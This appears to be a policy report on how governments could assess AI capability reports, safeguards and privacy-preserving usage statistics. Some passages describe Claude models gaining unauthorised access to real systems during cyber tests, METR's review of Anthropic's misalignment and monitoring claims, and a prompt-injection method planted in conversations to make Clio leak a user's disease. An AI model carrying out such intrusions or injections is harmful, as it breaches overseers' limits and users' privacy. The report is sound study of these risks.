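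Two tests can portray the same improvement very differently. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). On Zero Energy, Sol found no solutions and Astra got a perfect score. Zero Energy has a single goal, so a model that falls slightly short scores the same as one that makes no progress. Irregular's challenges cover many levels of difficulty, so they can detect smaller gains. A government that had seen only Sol's Zero Energy results would have had little warning of Astra's capabilities.

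A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Testing for dangerous abilities has its own risks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cyber tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth because the search had overlooked a batch of transcripts, and it then widened the search to about 481 million. AISI also had an incident, after deliberately allowing internet access in a test. In a statement quoted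 by CyberScoop, it said that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the models' behaviour, which was more severe than it had expected. Governments that demand more tests of this kind will also have to pay for better containment.

### With and without safeguards

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public use. Anthropic says cyber tests are normally run without safeguards. Such a test shows what the model could do for someone who stole its weights or found a dependable way around its refusals, while a test with safeguards on shows what help an ordinary customer could get. A government needs the first result to decide how well a developer must guard its weights, and both to decide whether a public release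 is safe.

OpenAI reports a test with safeguards on, which used jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) to ask for forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. Between the same two models, the ability to break into Zero Energy went from no success to complete success. We can't tell from these figures whether the danger from criminals rose or fell, because the jailbreak requests and the network attack are different tasks, and an attacker needs much more than one successful request to complete an attack.

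OpenAI also chose the jailbreaks, and a determined attacker will try others. OpenAI says it checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, searched for new ones with automated attackers, and made the model refuse more kinds of requests from users it considers high-risk. How much the added refusals help depends on how well the company identifies those users, which a jailbreak score doesn't measure.

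Safeguards can also fail without the developer noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers. The company had missed the gap at the time and later raised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk. A developer writing a capability report during those months could have described its safeguards in good faith and still been wrong. Test results with safeguards on therefore need a date and a description of which protections were running, and the tests need repeating. Results without safeguards stay useful for longer because they still apply to that version of the model if its filters break.

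### An outside review of a developer's report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the developer's own 186-page assessment of risk, covering February to July 2026. It treats misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, as one of several sources of catastrophic risk. It makes numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably catch most of the harm misalignment might cause. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

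METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

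METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but for a different main reason: the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

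A supervisor should care about the reason for a risk rating as much as the rating itself. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, the next model may be safe too, but if it is safe because it is not very capable, each gain in capability reduces the margin of safety. An official who saw only a "low" rating would not know that the margin was shrinking. The published version also gave people outside government too favorable a picture of the monitoring.

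METR had much more access for a second review in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This is a reasonable compromise between a company and a private reviewer, but nobody else can check the reasoning. A government with a legal right to the full version could check it,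 but might still not reach a firm answer, because METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Outside review also seems to improve reports before they become final. METR reviewed two earlier Anthropic risk reports in the spring of 2026. By METR's account, each time it reviewed one version, Anthropic prepared changes, and METR wrote a second review.

### Computing power as a trigger

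A report can warn a government only if someone has to write it, and Anthropic's figures suggest that the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations is too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Unless the laws count operations in a way that adds a good deal to Anthropic's figures, a company could release some of the most capable models in the world without having to publish a report on them. Anthropic publishes risk reports anyway, but another developer might not.

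The problem will grow as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The requirement would fall tenfold, to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, in about 15 months. A fixed threshold would also still catch large models that may no longer be remarkable.

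Outsiders also find it hard to tell which models exceed the computing threshold for reporting. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator that relied on such estimates could wrongly accuse a company of failing to report, so the regulator would need the company's own records.

The great advantage of computing power as a trigger is still that a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas it can't know what a model will be able to do until the model exists. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A sensible law could keep the computing threshold as an early signal and add a second trigger based on test results. A developer would then have to report a model that broke into a well-defended network in testing, however little computing power went into it.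 The second trigger would depend on the quality of the tests, and a developer might avoid it by testing badly, so regulators would have to specify a minimum set of tests and update it often.

### From ability to effect

Even an accurate test of an ability may predict little about its effect on the world. Two 2026 studies of political and charitable persuasion show how large the difference can be. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A capability report with these results would alarm election officials.

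Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to a hidden influence campaign in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

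The studies are compatible because they measured different things. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI persuades when persuasion is its task, and compared it with human experts. Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion during ordinary use, where the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. They also found that AI could persuade people when it argued openly, which confirms that the ability exists. Covert persuasion had little effect, perhaps because people seldom raised the subject. An effect of one point could still matter in a close vote if a single chatbot served much of the electorate, and results might differ for other subjects. But an official who had read only the June study would probably have expected the covert campaign to have a far larger effect.

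Benchmarks can mislead about ordinary work too. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. All the tasks came from one organisation, and another employer might rank the models differently. Still, the comparison shows that a government can't assume two models with equal benchmark scores will be equally useful to a business, or to a criminal whose plan involves messy work that no benchmark covers.

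A good capability report covers the early steps between a model's abilities and actual harm well, and some of the middle steps. It can establish what a model can do if it states the version, the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and any errors in the setup. It can describe access because the developer knows who will be able to use the model at release. It can also cover safeguards if it gives results with and without them and identifies who chose the attacks. It can only estimate from simulations whether a real attack would succeed, and it contains no information about how many people try to misuse the model.

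## How can conversations be turned into statistics without exposing users?

To find out how many people try to misuse a model, a company has to sort through conversations that also contain medical histories, business plans and family quarrels. Employees cannot read the millions of messages that arrive each day, and most users would not want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses AI models to sort the conversations instead. Analysts who use this system, also called Clio, for research see descriptions of groups of conversations but not the conversations themselves.

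### From conversation to category

Clio usually starts with a random sample of conversations. A small model reads each one and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences each. The model is instructed to leave out names, places, phone numbers and other identifying details. Ordinary software records simpler features, such as the number of messages.

Another program turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A question about a broken dishwasher should get numbers close to those for a question about a broken washing machine, even if the two share few words. A standard method called k-means then sorts the conversations into a chosen number of groups, placing each in the group whose centre is nearest.

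A larger model names each group using 50 summaries from inside the group and 50 from just outside, which helps it find a name that sets the group apart. A big run produces thousands of groups, so the model also arranges them in a hierarchy. In one example, a request for a caption for a marketing video went into a group on social media captions. That group was part of a category on social media content, within a broader category on digital marketing.

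Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Counting accounts matters because one person might have had a hundred conversations about the same lawsuit. Finally, a model checks the name and description of each remaining group for private details, scoring them from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (contains nothing identifying). Scores of 1 and 2 count as failures.

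Tamkin and colleagues do not disclose the minimum sizes. They also keep the number of groups secret, because knowing it could help someone work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.

### Accuracy and cost

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, whose topics it already knew. Clio sorted 94% of them correctly under 20 headings. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think this was partly because the models tended to avoid such material and partly because some headings overlapped. For a supervisor looking for misuse, accuracy would probably be closer to 84%.

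The company also measured privacy at each stage, using 5,000 real conversations. The checking model found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. In a separate test, the checking model classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices, so a million would have cost about $490. Computing costs are therefore no obstacle to producing regular statistics. Human review probably costs much more.

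### Clio since 2024

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes two ways the results can mislead. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model will find a fault every time unless the question allows it to answer "nothing notable". The instructions for naming groups also slightly favour names that describe harm, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice".

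Two runs on the same data produce different groups of conversations, and about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics but can go into only one group. The 2024 accuracy tests covered only topics, so they don't show how well the system classifies Claude's behaviour or a user's mood. A supervisor therefore can't use the size of an alarming group to measure how common the behaviour is. Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure that.

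*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that OpenAI already turns conversations into statistics with software that removes personal details, sorts conversations under preset labels, and publishes only results that combine 100 users. Microsoft's system for health conversations is closer to Anthropic's Clio, which forms open-ended groups instead of using preset labels. Preset labels make it easier to compare one month with the next, but they can't reveal a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of. Open-ended groups sometimes can, as when Clio exposed a network of accounts that was producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

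### How small groups leak

Suppressing figures for small groups is meant to protect privacy, since a description that fits 100 people shouldn't identify any one of them. But readers can sometimes recover a missing number by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, a table reports that 70% of the users in a group of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% showed medium. The remaining conversation must have shown high frustration, even though the company suppressed that figure. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

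Two tables can together reveal one person's answer, even if each covers more than 100 people. If one covered all 120 employees of a firm and another covered everyone except the director, subtracting the second from the first would give the director's answer. A large group also gives no protection if all its members share the same secret. If a table showed that all 150 users in a group had asked about bankruptcy, it would reveal this about anyone known to be in the group.

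An attacker can also fill a group with their own conversations. Annamalai and colleagues tried this on a copy of Clio they built. They wrote 100 artificial medical conversations and added them, one at a time, to 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

With a minimum group size of 50, the attacker plants 49 copies of a message containing the known details. If the target's conversation lands in the same group, the group reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description of the group. The planted message also contains instructions disguised as ordinary text (prompt injection) for the first model to pass the message on unchanged and for the naming model to include the disease in its description.

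When the copy ran on Claude models, a cautious attacker, who answered only when a description clearly matched the target, named the disease for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. With Qwen, a family of open-weight models, the attacker answered for 65 targets and was right 98% of the time. In a further test, the checking model missed all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top privacy score. The stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender were common information. The checker did much better in Anthropic's test, possibly because that test used more obvious private details, such as names and addresses.

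The attack succeeded less often as the number of conversations grew. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded on 26% of targets with 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, but it considers planted conversations impractical. It publishes a study's sampling dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant them. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling and get past human reviewers. Anthropic commissioned an audit from privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

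Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors already flood Claude with conversations. They also built a stealthier attack, in which the published description looks like a harmless request for a paper on covid-19 and another disease, so a human reviewer could easily let it through.

The Imperial audit is weak evidence that this kind of attack would fail, because the auditors worked from finished descriptions and couldn't plant any conversations. Random sampling is a better defence because an attacker can plant more conversations but can't make Anthropic select the target's. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, for example, an attack on a person with a single relevant conversation would fail at least 99.9% of the time. A government that demanded statistics on every conversation would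 remove this protection.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy doesn't depend on anyone recognising what is private. It adds random noise to results, which limits how much one person's data can affect what is published. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

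Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E].

A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Many systems use a looser version that adds a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side.

Suppose a company publishes the number of users who asked for help with breaking into a computer network, and each user adds at most one to the count. A common method is to add random noise to the count, drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is the most that one user can change the count, divided by ε. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and the standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8.

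Including a particular user in the data can make any published result at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that their neighbour was in the count could raise that estimate to at most about 15% after seeing the result.

This noise barely affects large counts. Its standard deviation is about 0.03% of a true count of 10,000, but more than half of a true count of 5. When the true count is 5, the published figure will be wrong by 5 or more about one time in twelve.

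Each further release weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add together. If the same people can appear in twelve monthly tables at ε = 0.5, the total for the year is 6, and the factor of 1.65 becomes about 400. To keep the yearly total at 0.5, each table would get one-twelfth of it. The noise in each table would then have a standard deviation of about 34, which is too much to detect a count of 5.

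The rule that each user adds at most one to a count is just as important. If the company counted conversations and allowed up to 20 from each user, it would need 20 times as much noise to protect everything a user had written. Liu and colleagues protect only single conversations and describe protecting whole users as an open problem.

A system called URANIA applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. It adds noise when it groups conversations, measures the size of each group and counts keywords from a fixed list. A model then describes each group using only its most frequent keywords. The model has no access to the conversations, so it can't copy private details from them.

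URANIA loses much detail in exchange for privacy. It captured 72% of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio at its weakest privacy setting but only 8% at its strongest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting uses a total ε of 5, ten times the value in the example above.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on URANIA. At an ε of 25, which is far too weak for normal use, the cautious attacker was right 48% of the time with Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. At an even weaker setting of 50, it was right 65% of the time. Noise therefore helped even at weak settings, but a company that advertises differential privacy without disclosing its ε tells the public very little about how well it protects users.

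### Sending in a question and getting back an answer

Outsiders can also study usage data without receiving a copy. They send a question to a secure environment, where software analyses the conversations and returns only the answer. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, suggested that AI companies offer this, either through monitored "data clean rooms" or by running the queries themselves. At the time, he knew of no AI company that shared usage data with outside researchers.

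Anthropic's 2026 pilot took the second approach. The researchers wrote questions and tried them on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff then reviewed the questions, and the company ran them on real conversations. Its employees read every group description before release and removed or redacted fewer than 5% of the groups in each study, mainly to hide ways around Claude's safeguards.

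Nobody could check the final answers against the conversations, so mistakes were hard to catch. Some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic removed one question's results from the Oxford study because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had distorted them. A supervisor using such a service would also have to trust that the company had run the question as written.

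*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that requires less trust in the company. It runs in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that encrypt their memory and can prove to outsiders which program they are running. A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A separate service, also in sealed hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Inside the sealed environment, a model sorts each upload into categories, and only differentially private totals leave it. The code is open source, and outsiders can check a public log to see which versions may handle the data.

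Google already uses the system in its products, but some gaps remain. An operator might still learn something from side channels, such as how long a program runs or how large an encrypted file is. The system's protection also depends on the chip maker and the operator not working together, and it currently covers each upload separately rather than all of a user's uploads together.

| Step | Who or what users and supervisors must trust in Anthropic Insights | Who or what they must trust in Google's system |
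|---|---|---|
| Storing conversations | Anthropic, including the few employees who can open them | The user's device and the encryption |
| Summarising or sorting each one | A Claude model, to leave out private details | The chip maker, to keep the operator out |
| Grouping and counting | Anthropic, to apply its unpublished minimums | Open-source code that outsiders can inspect |
| Releasing the result | A checking model and human reviewers | The noise and the chosen ε |
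| Using complete data and a fair question | Anthropic | The operator |

The last row matters most to a government. Google's design protects users from a prying operator, but it does not protect a supervisor from a company that leaves out embarrassing conversations or adds fake ones. The public log also doesn't have to show what the model was asked. An operator could count the supporters of a banned political party, and the system would hide each person's answer but reveal the total.

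### Rare dangerous uses

Protections that hide individuals also hide rare dangerous uses. If five people in a month ask a model for help attacking hospital networks, they will not appear as a separate group when the minimum group size is 50. Clio may instead place their conversations in a larger group on network security, with a name that describes the legitimate conversations that make up most of it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

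A fixed category with differential privacy does somewhat better. With ε = 0.5, a supervisor could easily tell 5 such users from 500, whereas a minimum of 100 would hide counts of both 5 and 95. Small changes would still be hard to distinguish from noise. If the true number doubled from 5 to 10 the next month, the noise in the difference between the two published figures would have a standard deviation of 4, almost as large as the increase.

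Classification errors can inflate a count even without any privacy protection. If five of 100,000 conversations are real requests for help with an attack, and the classifier catches all five but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the count would be about 105, of which about 100 would be innocent. Someone would have to read all of the flagged conversations to find the five.

When Anthropic looks for misuse, it therefore switches off Clio's minimum group sizes and final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised employees trace a group back to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. This version of Clio helped Anthropic find and ban the spam network. It still leaves out some customers with zero-retention agreements, so a criminal using one of those accounts might not appear in either version.

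## What usage statistics could governments receive, and what have they shown?

A government that wants statistics on AI use must first decide which figures to request. In his report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, Nicholas describes a "use case information gap", meaning that officials don't know how common the various harms from AI are and so can't tell which ones deserve their limited money and staff. They also can't investigate harms they haven't heard of.

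### Figures a government could request

Stein and colleagues listed figures that governments could start requesting from AI companies. They drew on information that has proved useful in other regulated industries, and gave a use and a drawback for each figure.

| Figure | What a government could do with it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total requests | Follow the growth of AI and direct research accordingly | Coarse, and a survey may do as well |
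| Requests by industry | Spot critical sectors that rely too much on AI or on one supplier | May show competitors where the gaps in the market are |
| Requests by region | Compare local AI use with economic results | Same |
| Minutes of downtime | Limit the damage from outages as reliance grows | Competition already pushes companies to avoid outages |
| Purpose of requests, such as screening job applications | Decide which uses to regulate first | May show competitors where the gaps in the market are |
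| Use of tools, such as a web browser | Judge how far AI systems can act on their own | May reveal proprietary information |
| Anonymised chats, with users' consent | Study over-reliance, failed safeguards and flattery by models | Privacy, and people who know they are sharing may not be typical |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse and how well safeguards work | May discourage companies from looking for misuse, and may help attackers |

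Companies that run models can usually supply the first four figures, and companies that build applications can usually supply the next three, so a government would have to ask both.

Statistics on the purpose of requests are probably the most useful to a regulator. If recruiters at many companies use the same few AI systems to screen applications, one biased system could reject the same people at one company after another. These statistics could show how common such screening is, and a regulator could then test the main systems for bias. They would not show by themselves whether a system was biased, which is one reason Stein and colleagues want governments to combine them with economic data and surveys of the people affected.

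Monitoring downtime has a precedent in finance, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority tracks how often payment services such as Visa are available. The number of minutes means little without figures on who lost the service, because an hour's outage is a much more serious problem for a hospital that uses the model to sort urgent referrals than for someone writing a speech.

Governments won't know at the start which figures are informative. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments request one figure, analyse it, judge whether it helped and then ask a better question. To do this, they would have to hire or fund staff who understand the data.

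### Three routes to the data

CDT's report describes three ways for outsiders to get a company's usage data: data donation, transparency reports and direct access. With data donation, users hand over copies of their own conversations, as they did for WildChat. The AI company doesn't have to agree, but the donors may differ from other users, and they may avoid embarrassing subjects because they know someone will read what they write.

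Companies publish usage totals in transparency reports. These totals can cover every user, including people who would never donate a conversation, but the company decides what to count. Nicholas warns that companies may hesitate to share data showing that people use their products for "unsavory purposes".

Direct access lets outsiders answer their own questions using a company's records, as groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR did in Anthropic's pilot. Anthropic limited its contractual right to review their work to users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers were free to publish results that embarrassed the company. These terms are a good model for independence, but this kind of access lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

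A government could make any of these routes mandatory or voluntary. Stein and colleagues note that voluntary arrangements are less burdensome and more flexible but depend on companies' goodwill, so the companies that supply the most information may not be typical of the industry.

### The Workforce Transparency Act

The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill before the US Senate, would set up a voluntary programme for AI companies to send usage statistics to the Department of Labor. The department would run it through the Bureau of Labor Statistics in coordination with the Census Bureau. Business customers could also take part, so a bank could report on its own employees' use of AI. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the bill on April 30, and the Senate referred it the same day to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

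The bill lists four kinds of data:

- the share of interactions in broad activities, such as writing, coding, research or translation
- the same breakdown by state or metropolitan area
- the same breakdown by age range, for adults only
- changes in these patterns over time

None of the four covers misuse, refusals or accidents. The bill's purpose is to help officials plan for changes in jobs and training.

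Companies could submit only data that is at least 91 days old, although a first submission would also cover the preceding two years. The delay presumably keeps competitors from learning about current demand. It would do little harm to employment statistics but would make the data nearly useless for early warning of an attack.

The bill's privacy rules bar a company from submitting personal data, figures about a particular employer or customer, trade secrets, or anything that its contracts or its own policies commit it to protecting. The last exclusion could remove a lot of data. AI companies write their own policies and negotiate their own contracts, so they would have considerable control over what the law forbids them to share. Large employers are also the customers most likely to insist on confidentiality, so the data could be thinnest on workplaces even though the bill is about work.

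The Labor Department would publish the figures in an online database without attributing any to a particular company. This protects the participants, but it could make trends hard to interpret. For example, one company might report 10 million conversations in the first year, 10% of them about coding. If a second company joined the next year with another 10 million, 40% of them about coding, the published share would rise from 10% to 25% even if nobody had changed their habits. The department could also publish a series for a fixed group of companies, but if the group had only two or three members, readers might work out each company's figures.

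No company would have to take part, and federal agencies could not draw an "adverse inference" against one that refused. The only sanction would be a court order against a participant that knowingly and wilfully misrepresents its data. A company with an embarrassing trend could stop reporting instead of lying about it.

### Compulsory statistics

The political writer Anton Leicht would go further and require AI developers to share detailed usage data with statistical agencies. He made this proposal in the journal *American Affairs*, according to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026). His broader aim is to make it cheaper for firms to equip workers with AI than to replace them, and officials can't tell whether such a policy works unless they know whether firms are equipping workers or replacing them.

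Stein and colleagues suggest Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which allows the Office for National Statistics to require data from businesses through binding surveys, as a framework for requests about AI. They also point to Articles 72 and 73 of the EU's AI Act, which require some monitoring of AI systems after they reach the market and the reporting of serious incidents. These articles concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so they would not produce general statistics on what people do with chatbots.

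Requiring companies to report would stop them from dropping out when their figures look bad, but it would not make the figures comparable. Each company could still define "coding" or "personal use" in its own way, so the rules would also need common definitions and someone to check that companies followed them. The Workforce Transparency Act partly meets this need by having the Labor Secretary set the activity categories.

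### How widely people use AI

In the meantime, companies have published many usage statistics voluntarily. Microsoft has estimated the share of each country's working-age population that uses AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* says the company starts with anonymised telemetry, the data that software automatically sends back to its maker, and adjusts it for people's access to devices and for use on phones. The estimates cover 148 economies and correlate strongly with GDP. In poorer countries, AI use among people who are online is high enough to suggest substantial unmet demand among those who are not.

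The adjustments matter a great deal where many people have only a phone. In a hypothetical country with 10 million working-age adults, 3 million use a computer, 5 million have only a phone, and 2 million have neither. Telemetry suggests that 30% of the computer users, or 900,000 people, use AI. If phone-only adults use AI at the same rate, the national share is 24%. If they use it at half that rate, the share is 16.5%. A government with a large phone-only population should check such an estimate with a survey before using it for planning.

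OpenAI can count its own users. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* cites OpenAI's estimate that 30% of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT every week by mid-2025. But a government can't add up such figures from several companies to get the total number of users, because many people use more than one chatbot. In Epoch AI's poll of registered voters, about 35% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Google's Gemini. The share that had used at least one could be anywhere from 35% to 59%, depending on the overlap.

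Outsiders can also measure the spread of AI without any company's records. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counts unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites from February 2024 to March 2026. These counts provide an independent check on the companies and use one method for all three. They don't show what visitors asked, and they leave out businesses that connect their software directly to a model.

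### What people use it for

Company records are much more detailed on this question. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on how people use Claude, and its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations by what they produced. The most common results were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). These figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, an Anthropic product that carries out longer tasks. More than 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing were personal, while 80% of those that produced marketing content were for work.

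Earlier editions each used a sample from a single week, but Anthropic now samples a small share of conversations every day, and the results show that a single week can be misleading. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a statistics office that took its annual sample in mid-April would greatly overestimate how common they are over the year.

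The series also tracks whether use is spreading to new kinds of work. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February, down from 24% in November, partly because coding work was moving from the chat website to businesses' direct connections. A government that looked only at the website might have wrongly concluded that programmers were losing interest in AI.

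OpenAI's main study covered more than a million ChatGPT conversations. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises its findings: young adults were the most active users, the gender gap had narrowed, and people with more education used ChatGPT more for work.

OpenAI now updates its figures through a public data project called Signals, launched in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) describes the October release, which covers 165 work activities, such as preparing teaching materials or analysing business data, in nearly 100 countries. Anyone can download the data, so a labour ministry could already compare its country's figures with employment records without a new law or access to conversations. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* adds figures on users' ages in 111 countries, though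 these rely on self-reported ages.

Google released a usage study called ATLAS in July 2026. According to *What Google's new AI study tells us about how we really use AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), it used 15 million conversations from more than 150 countries. The sample included conversations from the Gemini app and AI mode in Google Search, as well as requests from outside software.

### Tasks are not jobs

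Most of these studies try to connect conversations with occupations. A chatbot company usually doesn't know its users' jobs, so it has a model match each conversation to an entry in a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation.

*Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares how three companies classified their users' conversations. Anthropic used Claude to match about a million conversations to detailed tasks arranged in three levels. Microsoft used GPT-4o to match about 200,000 Copilot conversations to broader work activities. OpenAI used GPT-5 mini to match about a million conversations to the same activities, then reported the results at a still broader level. Two companies could therefore publish different shares for "analysis" even if people used their AI in the same way.

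They may also count different things, such as conversations or messages. Suppose 50 conversations about recipes have two messages each, and 50 about coding have eight each. Coding makes up half of the conversations but 80% of the messages. The problem is worse when AI agents do the work. In Anthropic's June report, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median session that produced one in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had a single human prompt. Counting messages would make the Claude Code sessions look trivial, although the AI did more of the work in them.

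Even a correct match between a conversation and a task may reveal little about the user's occupation. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks that traditionally belong to an occupation other than the user's own. Among messages about occupation-specific tasks, the share was 43.5%. Together, these figures imply that about 39% of work messages concerned occupation-specific tasks, and that the other 61% concerned general activities that could be part of almost anyone's job.

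Anthropic found a similar mismatch when it linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for other things, such as writing or analysis. A ministry that relied on the 4% figure would wrongly conclude that few managers use AI.

Surveys of workers avoid this problem by asking people their occupation. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative US survey and concluded that measures based on chat logs put too many conversations into generic activities. It also found that adoption was "widespread but shallow". Workers used AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers used it. Chat logs can't show this because they contain no information about people who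 don't use AI.

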